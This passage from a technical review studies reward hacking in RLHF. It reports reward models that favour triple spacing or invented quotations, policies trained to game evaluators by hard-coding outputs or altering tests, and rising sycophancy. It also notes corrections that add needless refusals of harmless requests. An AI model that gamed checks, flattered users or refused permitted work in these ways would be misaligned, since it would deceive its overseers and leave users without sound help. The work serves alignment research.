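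They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 20 topics. Seven of the topics produced 17 candidates in total, and 10 of these held up for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts.

The strangest feature was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the reward by 0.76. Extra spacing raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The preference appeared in most but not all conversational topics.

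More worryingly, on questions about plausible events that never happened, the reward model favored answers that included a made-up quotation from an official or agency. The researchers suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute to cover any specific but false details about the event. Including such details raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge chose those answers only 16% of the time.

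This reward model scores 86.5% on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench and also led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so good performance on the named features did not mean that only minor biases remained.

A policy won't necessarily learn all of these biases. Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02 when they trained a policy against this same reward model. At that value, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of a triple-spaced answer, relative to the same answer with normal spacing, by about 800 million. But PPO and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes, so a policy that never writes triple spaces will never get the bonus for them. Language models already invent details, so a policy would soon come across the bonus for doing so, which is also six times as large as the one for triple spacing. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy speculate that such a preference may help explain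 why RLHF makes models more convincing. They did not train a policy to see which of the ten biases it would exploit.

The search can also miss many biases. It starts from the answers of ordinary language models, so it is unlikely to find an exploit that appears only after heavy optimization. It will also miss any bias that the judge shares or that nobody can describe in a short phrase. The ten biases show that unlisted ones exist, but not how many there are. A separate search in *RewardExplainer* found six candidate mechanisms in just 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model.

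### Whether exploits can be counted separately

Researchers keep finding more biases in reward models, but some evidence suggests that these biases aren't separate. If they aren't, measuring the damage from each one and adding up the results won't explain overoptimization.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called the Hacker to exploit a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal features, and the Hacker earned more reward when it escaped detection. One Hacker trained only on programming tasks, where it could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the tests. Its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress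 the others.

The Auditor reads the reward model's features, so its success on new exploits suggests that the reward model represents different exploits similarly. The Hacker's sycophancy must instead come from the policy, since it appeared without a reward. This would fit a hypothesis in the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues that individual exploits are instances of one general strategy of finding where the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task. But the Hacker was trained to evade detection, unlike ordinary policies, so ordinary training may produce less spillover.

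The same experiments included ODIN, so they can show whether removing length reduces other exploits. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer, and code gaming is how often it cheated on a programming task.

| | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
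| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ODIN undid more than half of the rise in sycophancy, but it also reduced helpfulness by 12 points. For each point of helpfulness lost, ODIN removed 1.6 points of sycophancy and the KL penalty removed 1.5. This is not strong evidence that length and sycophancy are connected, because ODIN may simply have weakened the optimization. Weaker optimization is harder to accept as the explanation for code gaming, which ODIN reduced by more than the KL penalty did while losing less performance. If ODIN's second head was still learning length in that experiment, length and cheating on tests were more closely related than one would expect.

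The Auditor did much better than either, keeping sycophancy near its starting level with almost no loss of helpfulness. It needs examples of exploitation to learn from, though not a list of features. Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good answers against task-specific measures, which are available only for exploits that someone already knows how to detect.

Because exploits overlap, adding up their effects is misleading. Suppose overoptimization lowers gold reward by 10 points. Removing length alone recovers 6 of them, removing sycophancy alone recovers 5, and removing both recovers 7. The separate results add up to 11, more than the whole loss, and only the experiment that removes both features shows that 3 points are still unexplained.

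Even measuring one feature requires holding the others constant. To test biases other than length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) keeps only pairs in which the rejected response is at most twice as long as the preferred one, so length could still affect the result considerably.

The names can also be misleading. Made-up quotations turned out to be one case of a wider preference for invented detail, so a list that included both would count the same problem twice. Other names, such as "length", cover several problems.

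## When a length penalty moves the problem to another feature

Because spurious features overlap, removing one from a reward can change how much a policy uses the others. Lamparth and colleagues studied reward bias substitution, their term for cases in which a policy moves to another spurious feature and its answers get no better. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar effect in image recognition, where classifiers trained not to rely on one known shortcut relied more on another.

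### A length penalty in GRPO

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported a training experiment designed to show substitution in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had found ten unlisted biases. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds. Every run took 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four responses per prompt and a cap of 256 tokens.

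They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without offering choices. The policy had to answer each MMLU question with a single letter. For each TriviaQA question, it gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the known one. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last row of the table shows how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

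| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
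| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Ranking score | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Abandons correct answer | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The strongest penalty made answers 17% shorter and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. The policies became slightly more confident even though they were wrong much more often. GRPO without a penalty kept accuracy and calibration at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Rescaling the stated probabilities couldn't repair it, because that would change neither the accuracy nor the ranking of answers by confidence.

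Most of the rise in calibration error comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher stated confidence accounts for the other 0.04.

The four runs with λ = 8 also differed a lot. The interval on TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52, so at least one run must have scored around 0.29 or lower, losing about half its accuracy, and at least one must have scored around 0.52 or higher, losing very little. The intermediate penalty had no statistically clear effect on accuracy or calibration.

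### Do reward models favour confident answers?

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Language models often write longer answers when they are unsure because they add qualifications and alternatives. Cutting a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but it may have been" reduces the length penalty, and it also raises the reward model's score if that model penalizes hedging. Both effects push the policy toward sounding more certain than it should.

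There is good evidence that reward models rate hedged responses lower. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested this on RewardBench by attaching a high or a low numerical confidence score to the same response. Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the one people had rejected. The copies were otherwise identical, so neither length nor content could explain the difference.

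*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looks at certainty and doubt expressed in ordinary words instead of numbers. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. A policy would therefore gain by dropping its hedges but not by adding "I'm absolutely sure". In the human preference data behind such models, labellers were likewise biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

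Fein and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer reward models, including the one in the GRPO experiment. Their test with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" showed that a hedge can make a reward model reject a correct answer. But a more confident answer doesn't always score higher. In their test of confidence labels, the GRPO experiment's reward model tended to prefer higher confidence for correct answers.

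None of these tests used answers from the GRPO runs. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the reward came to depend more on confidence as the policies changed. They suggest testing this by comparing answers to the same prompt and measuring how reward varies with stated confidence at a fixed length.

### How removing one feature can increase another

A small example shows how substitution can arise even when a correction removes exactly the intended feature. Describe each response by a list of features, y, and suppose that in the starting policy's responses these are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Let the reward be a weighted sum, c · y. By the formula for the optimal policy, the new distribution is proportional to

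exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + c · y/β).

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of

Σc/β.

The average of each feature therefore depends on the weights of all the features that correlate with it. Take just length and confidence, each with a variance of 1, and let their correlation be ρ. If the reward pays a for length and b for confidence, then

length shifts by (a + ρb)/β and confidence shifts by (ρa + b)/β.

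The table applies these formulas with β = 1.

| Correlation, ρ | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

If length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, longer answers tend to be less confident. A reward with a weight of 1 on each feature raises both by 0.5. If developers then remove the weight on length, answers get shorter and the increase in confidence doubles to 1.0, because the reward for length had been partly offsetting the reward for confidence. The weight on confidence is still 1, so developers who check the corrected reward would find that length no longer affects it and nothing else has changed.

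If length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, removing the reward for length makes both grow less. Length still grows by 0.5, because longer answers tend to be more confident and confidence is still rewarded. A policy can therefore keep producing longer answers even after a perfect correction for length.

In the last row, the reward penalizes length and doesn't reward confidence, yet confidence rises by 0.5 because shorter answers tend to be more confident. The rise in stated confidence in the GRPO experiment could likewise have come from a correlation between length and confidence in the starting model, so it doesn't show that the reward model rewarded confidence.

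The term "redirected" optimization pressure can be misleading for the same reason. It suggests that a fixed amount of pressure must go somewhere, but a correction can increase the pressure on other features, decrease it, or leave it unchanged, depending on the correlations.

It is hard to predict whether a length penalty will increase or reduce sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, which suggests that penalizing length would increase sycophancy. But Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased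 the other, which suggests that penalizing length would reduce sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often policies abandoned correct answers.

### Other explanations for the GRPO result

The penalty was probably much larger than the length bias it was meant to remove. Lamparth and colleagues set λ by hand instead of first estimating the bias. In their best-of-64 retest, this reward model's within-prompt correlation with length was only 0.134. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, and their scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the score rises by about 0.134 × 9/60 = 0.02 points per token. Setting λ = 8 subtracts 0.08 points per token, which would leave a preference for shorter answers three times as strong as the original preference for longer ones. For λ = 8 to only cancel the bias, the scores would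 need a standard deviation of about 36 points. That seems far too high, since the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 10.7 points for a sister model.

There was also little length exploitation to correct, since average length grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty. The 256-token cap may have limited this growth. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about policies that are free to write much more. Either way, it shows that a strong penalty can damage a policy that hardly had a length problem. This is a useful warning because penalties are commonly set by hand, but it doesn't show that removing a length bias creates a confidence bias.

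The fall in TriviaQA accuracy might also come from terse or incomplete answers. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so brevity does no harm there. On TriviaQA, a policy that has learned to be brief might leave out part of a name or the probability, or might not attempt an answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely explanation, partly because the judge compared each answer with the known correct one. However, the judge would presumably mark a missing answer as wrong too.

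A small inconsistency in the averages may be a sign of this. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy if both are computed on the same answers. At λ = 8 the gap is 0.43 and the calibration error is 0.41, a difference slightly too large to be due to rounding. Perhaps replies without a readable probability were counted as wrong but left out of the calibration figures. In that case, some of the lost accuracy was a failure to follow the required format. Brevity can't easily explain everything, though. Answers of 170 tokens aren't very short, and the lower ranking score suggests that stated confidence had also become a worse guide to which answers were right. Reading the replies from the worst run would probably settle the question.

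TriviaQA is a narrow measure of quality. The policies were trained on general requests, but Lamparth and colleagues did not report whether judges thought the answers to such requests got better or worse. They also compared policies at equal training steps rather than equal KL divergence, so the penalized policies may have moved further from the starting model. After 600 steps, the policies were still far from the optimum in the Gaussian example. With λ = 8 and β = 0.02, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer by e⁴, or about 55, for every token it saves, so the example can suggest the direction of a change but not its size.

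Support from other training experiments is weak. Miao and colleagues saw needless refusals after a length penalty in PPO, but did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to a reward for relevance and found that answers got shorter while the rewards for factuality and completeness fell. Those rewards came from the reward models used in training, so they don't establish that true quality fell. The GRPO experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it seems not to have been independently replicated. The harm from the strongest penalty is fairly well established for that setup, but the explanation through confidence is not.

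### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any untargeted spurious feature changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with drift |
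| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The λ = 8 runs are classified as substitution, where confidence is the other spurious feature and TriviaQA accuracy is the measure of true quality.

A real improvement can hide a new problem, so it is useful to distinguish a correction that simply succeeds from one that succeeds but also increases another unwanted feature. If a correction makes answers much more relevant but slightly more flattering, judges will report a gain, and developers may then have to remove the flattery.

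"Substitution" is a less apt name for its category, because the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In the Gaussian example with positive correlation, removing the reward for length lowered the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. If quality had stayed the same or fallen, this would count as substitution, even though the policy was exploiting confidence less than before.

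The definition also doesn't require the other feature to have caused the loss of quality. Suppose the Gaussian example has a third feature, quality, which is rewarded and is uncorrelated with confidence. Removing a reward of a per unit of length changes average confidence by −a/β times the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by −a/β times the correlation between length and quality. If longer answers tended to be better, quality falls as it would under overcorrection, regardless of how confidence changes. The same could be true of the GRPO experiment, where the penalty might have lowered accuracy and raised confidence separately.

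### Why audit data can't separate the outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on audit data, such as the fixed pairs of answers in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such data can reliably distinguish success, success with drift, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the data.

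The proof uses the three-feature example. The reward model pays one point each for length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes the payment for length. In the audit data, the three features are independent. Now let developers use this same corrected reward to train four different starting models, whose answers differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With β = 1 the results are:

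| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with drift |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same audit data, reward model and correction, so any benchmark would give the same score in every row. Only the starting model differs, and the audit data contain no information about it, so more test questions, more features or better labels would not help.

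In the substitution row, confidence falls, although the word "substitution" implies that it should rise. The proof doesn't depend on the direction of this change. If that row's length–confidence correlation is changed to −0.5, confidence rises by 0.5, while quality falls by the same amount as before and the audit scores stay the same.

The proof requires the audit data to differ from the starting model's own answers. If developers audit the starting model's answers, know β and know the true reward, they can estimate the result without training anything. They weight each answer by exp(reward/β), rescale the weights for each prompt, and calculate the weighted averages of quality and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this is unreliable when the optimized policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. The number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially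 with the KL divergence, so 10 nats would require on the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000, answers per prompt.

Audit scores may still predict outcomes fairly well, even though the theorem shows that they can't guarantee them. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and its policies' performance was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The correlations may be weaker for debiased models, because these reward models differed in label noise rather than in which bias had been removed.

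The choice of audit data can also change the correction. Suppose the reward includes a length term, y + y², where y is length relative to the starting model's average. If a developer estimates the bias from answers centred on that average, the slope is 1.0, and the developer subtracts it. If the audit answers are centred 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the slope is −1.4, and subtracting it adds a length bonus. In a simulation with otherwise identical settings, Lamparth and colleagues found that quality fell by 0.10 with the first correction and rose by 0.14 with the second. Measuring the bias closer to the starting model's own answers produced the worse policy because longer answers were better in this simulation.

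### What developers would have to measure

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can distinguish the outcomes once they measure true quality and every relevant spurious feature in answers from both the policy trained before the correction and the one trained after it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of true quality or a complete list of spurious features. With an incomplete list, developers can conclude at most that no measured feature changed.

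Real measurements never show a change of exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the statistical margin of error as no change. Whether a correction counts as a success or a success with drift then depends partly on sample size. With enough data, almost any correction will have a detectable effect on some other feature, and nearly every success will become a success with drift. Checking many features also produces false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution. A developer would probably do better to decide in advance how large a change in each feature would matter.

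Their practical advice is sensible and mostly cheap:

- Use the corrected reward in best-of-n or a short training run, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.
- Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different family.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in scale alters how far the policy moves without altering any ranking.
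- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the same correction. If one of them improves on the uncorrected reward, the full version was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

The last test would have been especially informative in the GRPO experiment. Even the weaker penalty, λ = 4, was about twice as large as the bias by the rough estimate above, so the experiment can't show whether a well-chosen penalty would have caused harm.

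### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and preference training, including most of the main methods for removing length bias. None reported enough evidence to certify success.

Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the 30 methods. Published experiments showed this for length balancing (Singhal and colleagues), its repetition (Bu and colleagues), and the length penalty for DPO (Park and colleagues). The best-of-64 retest by Lamparth's own team showed it for score calibration and the length probe. One bad result puts a method in this group, even if the method usually helped, as the probe did. No one measured enough other features to tell whether these failures were substitution or overcorrection.

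Another twelve works, including ODIN, RRM and Crome, reported better policies but didn't track the other spurious features that might have changed. A few measured length, and Srivastava and colleagues, who developed Crome, also counted refusals. Answers chosen by Crome refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those chosen by the ordinary reward model, at every number of samples tested. The increase is small, but the other papers could not have detected a side effect like this because they didn't count refusals. None of the 30 works measured stated confidence in a policy's answers.

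For the remaining thirteen, the published results don't show how the correction itself changed the quality of a policy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's internal features and subtracted its output from the reward. They then chose the best of up to 32 pieces of feedback on poems. With one reward model, choosing from more samples made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the corrected one. The correction reduced sycophancy, but they did not measure the quality of the feedback, which could have become harsher or vaguer without affecting the sycophancy result.

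The survey shows only that evidence is missing. Several of the methods probably did improve their policies, and few corrections of any kind would meet the standard of no detectable change in any other spurious feature. Still, the most important gap would have been easy to narrow. Answers from before and after the correction already existed for the twelve works with better policies, and could have been checked for hedging, flattery and needless refusals.

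## Measuring how much exploitation is left unexplained

To measure how much of any lost quality is caused by features such as hedging or needless refusals, researchers have to compare how far quality falls under strong optimization with and without a correction. Counting hedges or refusals would show only which features changed after the correction. Most of the figures from the experiments so far don't measure the difference in lost quality.

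### What the published figures measure

| What the figure measures | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain in proxy reward that doesn't come from longer answers | Singhal and colleagues, on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack | 2%, 27% and 53% |
| Share of the variance in reward that length explains | *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* | 28% before correction, 22% after |
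| Win rate after a correction for length | Liu and colleagues, with an ordinary reward model and with RRM | 33% and 52% |
| Loss of gold reward as optimization continues | Li and colleagues, with a mathematics critic | 6.7 points without correction, 2.1 to 13.0 with it |

The second row squares the correlations between reward and length, which were 0.533 and 0.468. Only the last row measures lost quality, so only that kind of figure is directly relevant to the unexplained share of exploitation.

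You can't infer how much quality a policy has lost from how much proxy reward it has gained, because features that raise the reward equally can do very different amounts of harm. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against a judge model that graded answers with rubrics. To plant a bias, they added 0.5 to the grade whenever a second judge found a chosen feature. They also trained a policy on each dataset without any bonus. The table gives each policy's score on a benchmark for the skill it was trained on.

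| | Health questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 | – |
| Bonus for a set format | – | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Every bonus was 0.5, but the effects on health questions differed. The policy trained with a bonus for particular words scored 3.0 points lower than the policy without a planted bias, and the one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 11.3 points lower. Part of the difference may come from when each policy began exploiting its bonus. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and in two further runs it never began.

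The variance that length explains depends on how much length varies in the sample. If a policy learns to write exactly 250 tokens every time, length explains none of the variance among its answers, even if the policy settled on 250 tokens by exploiting a length bonus.

A length-controlled win rate reflects quality, but it usually compares policies at only one level of optimization. A debiased reward model can produce the better policy at that level, and quality can still fall steeply with further optimization. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) compares many PPO runs by win rate and finds that its method has an advantage over a reward model with a length penalty, but this doesn't show how much overoptimization is left.

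Effects measured separately don't sum to the total effect either. In the earlier example, the effects of length and sycophancy overlapped, so their sum was larger than their combined effect. *HARVE* (2026), which edits the weights of a reward model's last layer, found the opposite. It split the directions associated with reward hacking into a style component and a remainder. Removing either one helped only a little, but removing the whole directions raised the rate at which the reward model preferred the better response by 16.67 percentage points on average. Testing only the two parts would have led to the wrong conclusion that most of the problem had another source.

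### Defining the unexplained share

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, as before, and let L(d) be the highest gold reward on a curve minus the gold reward at d. For a distance past the ordinary policy's peak,

unexplained share = L(d) after debiasing / L(d) before debiasing.

Both losses have to be computed with the same gold measure and training method, and at the same KL divergence. The loss after debiasing is zero until the debiased policy passes its own peak.

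The share of exploitation left unexplained depends heavily on where one measures it. In an example with invented numbers, if the curve from Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(a − b log d), has a = 1 and debiasing lowers b from 0.5 to 0.4, the curve's peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

| d | Gold reward before | Gold reward after | Loss before | Loss after | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 0.24 | 0 | 0% |
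| 7.39 | 0 | 1.48 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 12.18 | −3.05 | 0 | 4.40 | 1.79 | 41% |
| 20.09 | −10.04 | −4.02 | 11.40 | 5.81 | 51% |

Comparing the coefficients instead gives 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which is the share of a different shortfall. If neither curve bent, the gold reward would follow the straight line a·d. The shortfall from that line is b·d·log d, so debiasing leaves 80% of it at every distance beyond d = 1. The remaining share of the loss from the peak also approaches 80%, but only at distances far beyond any real training run.

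A third option is to compare the debiased policy with the ordinary policy's peak of 1.36. At d = 7.39 the debiased policy still scores 1.48, so by this standard it has lost nothing. Depending on the comparison, a researcher with these two curves could truthfully report that debiasing removed 20%, 77% or all of the overoptimization.

The coefficient also depends on the formula. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted this curve to win rates, a quadratic in d had about the same error. Comparing the quadratic's coefficients instead would generally give a different percentage.

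A low share can even come from a bad correction. Suppose debiasing removes useful signal and multiplies the whole gold curve by 0.6. The loss falls to 60% of its original value, but the policy is worse at every distance up to 7.39. Researchers would need to report both curves, or at least both peaks, to make the share informative.

KL divergence is an imperfect way to match an ordinary run with a debiased one. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and noted that a policy can move in ways unrelated to the reward. They suggest the proxy reward as another measure of how much optimization has occurred. That works for comparing training methods on one reward model, but debiasing changes the proxy reward, so its values aren't comparable between the two runs.

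Some reward-model error is not counted in the share. Independent, normally distributed errors slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it, so gold reward never peaks and then falls.

### Gold-reward curves for debiased rewards

There appears to be no published experiment that removes a named feature from a preference reward model and plots the gold reward against KL divergence with and without the correction. The closest is the experiment with a mathematics critic, whose gold measure is the share of AIME competition problems that a policy solves.

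Li and colleagues trained four policies directly on the critic's score, each with a different amount of length correction. The strength in the table is how much the correction varies within a group of eight answers, as a percentage of the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The 56% run applied the whole fitted curve, while the 16% and 34% runs held it constant beyond 2,828 and 3,558 tokens, respectively. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

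| Strength | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall (points) | Fall relative to the uncorrected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 6.7 | 100% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 2.1 | 31% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 5.8 | 87% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 13.0 | 194% |

The unexplained share comes out at 31%, 87% or 194%, depending on the strength of the correction. These estimates are unsound because the runs lasted for different numbers of steps and Li and colleagues did not report how far each policy had moved from its starting point. The uncorrected run stopped especially early. An older run on the critic's raw score, with a different starting policy and critic, lost 17 points of accuracy by step 100 and 32 by step 230, so a longer uncorrected run might have made all three shares much smaller.

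Some of each fall is also noise, because the peak is the highest of many evaluations on only 30 problems and tends to be inflated by luck. Ordinary PPO with checked answers fell from 25.0% to 21.7%, and the three runs that Li and colleagues stabilized with a pass-or-fail reward fell by between 2.4 and 6.2 points. Falls of 2.1, 5.8 and 6.7 points are therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

The 56% run clearly got worse. Even after a correction for picking the luckiest evaluation as the peak, its peak accuracy was 25.7%, 9.5 points above its final accuracy. A second run at the same strength, which calculated advantages within groups as GRPO does, fell from 28.3% to 15.8%.

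In the first of these runs, solutions grew longer, and the average number of times a solution stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9. This count correlated more strongly with accuracy (−0.87) than length did (−0.51). The correction was not designed to remove restatement from the reward, so restatement could count as an unlisted shortcut. But the corrected score had apparently begun to favour length, and restating the answer is an easy way to write more, so the restatement may just be a result of that overcorrection.

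The calculation is cleaner when researchers plant a bias by adding a bonus to the reward, because training without the bonus removes that bias completely. Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested their policies on a writing benchmark, where the starting model scored 4.5. After training on health questions, the policy with a bonus for self-praise scored 3.3 and the one without a planted bias scored 4.1. The first lost 1.2 points and the second lost 0.4, so about a third of the loss remained without the bonus. These losses are measured from the starting model rather than from a peak, and the scores are rounded to a tenth. The remaining third may not come from exploitation, since training on health questions could itself make a model worse at writing.

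Other recent work compares gold scores for ordinary and improved reward models, but changes too much at once to isolate the effect of one feature. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) built the reward from non-negative factors and pushed most of them towards zero during training. They tested best-of-n selection up to a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The ordinary reward model showed reward hacking as the divergence grew, while selection with the sparse model stayed in line with the gold reward.

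Reduced length bias may not explain this improvement in gold scores. On the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length did fall from 0.488 to 0.123. But the sparse model's average and its other scores imply a Hard accuracy of about 36%, compared with 82.9% on Easy comparisons. That gap of roughly 47 points is slightly wider than the ordinary model's 43, so answers with richer style seem to have kept their advantage. The better gold scores could come from removing other biases or from less noise in the reward.

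*APLOT* (2025) trains reward models with a margin that adapts to each pair of answers, and doesn't target a specific spurious feature. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises steadily over the whole range of KL divergence tested. However, the training data and the gold model both seem to come from the Skywork project. If the two share a bias, exploiting it would not lower the gold score.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, plotted longer curves without any debiasing. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. They measured quality by Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460,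 while its rating from the training judge rose. With an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, the gold rating peaked lower but was higher at step 460, at 542. The judge that looks better therefore depends on when training stops, and the same problem would affect a comparison between an ordinary and a debiased reward model.

### What the remaining loss could be

Even a reliable share would measure only the size of the remaining loss, not its cause. The simplest explanation is that the correction didn't fully remove the named feature. ODIN's quality head still scored the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher 73% of the time on its original dataset. Under the DPO length penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward for most policies on their own answers, although a policy with no length bias could produce a similar figure.

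Overcorrection can occur alongside incomplete removal. When Li and colleagues fitted the length correction they used with the pass-or-fail reward, the correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. The same curve removed too little of the bias for correct solutions and too much for incorrect ones. In preference training, the most likely case of overcorrection is the GRPO length penalty, which was several times larger than the bias by a rough estimate. The same experiment is the main evidence for substitution, though Lamparth and colleagues did not show that the policy's greater confidence caused its loss of accuracy.

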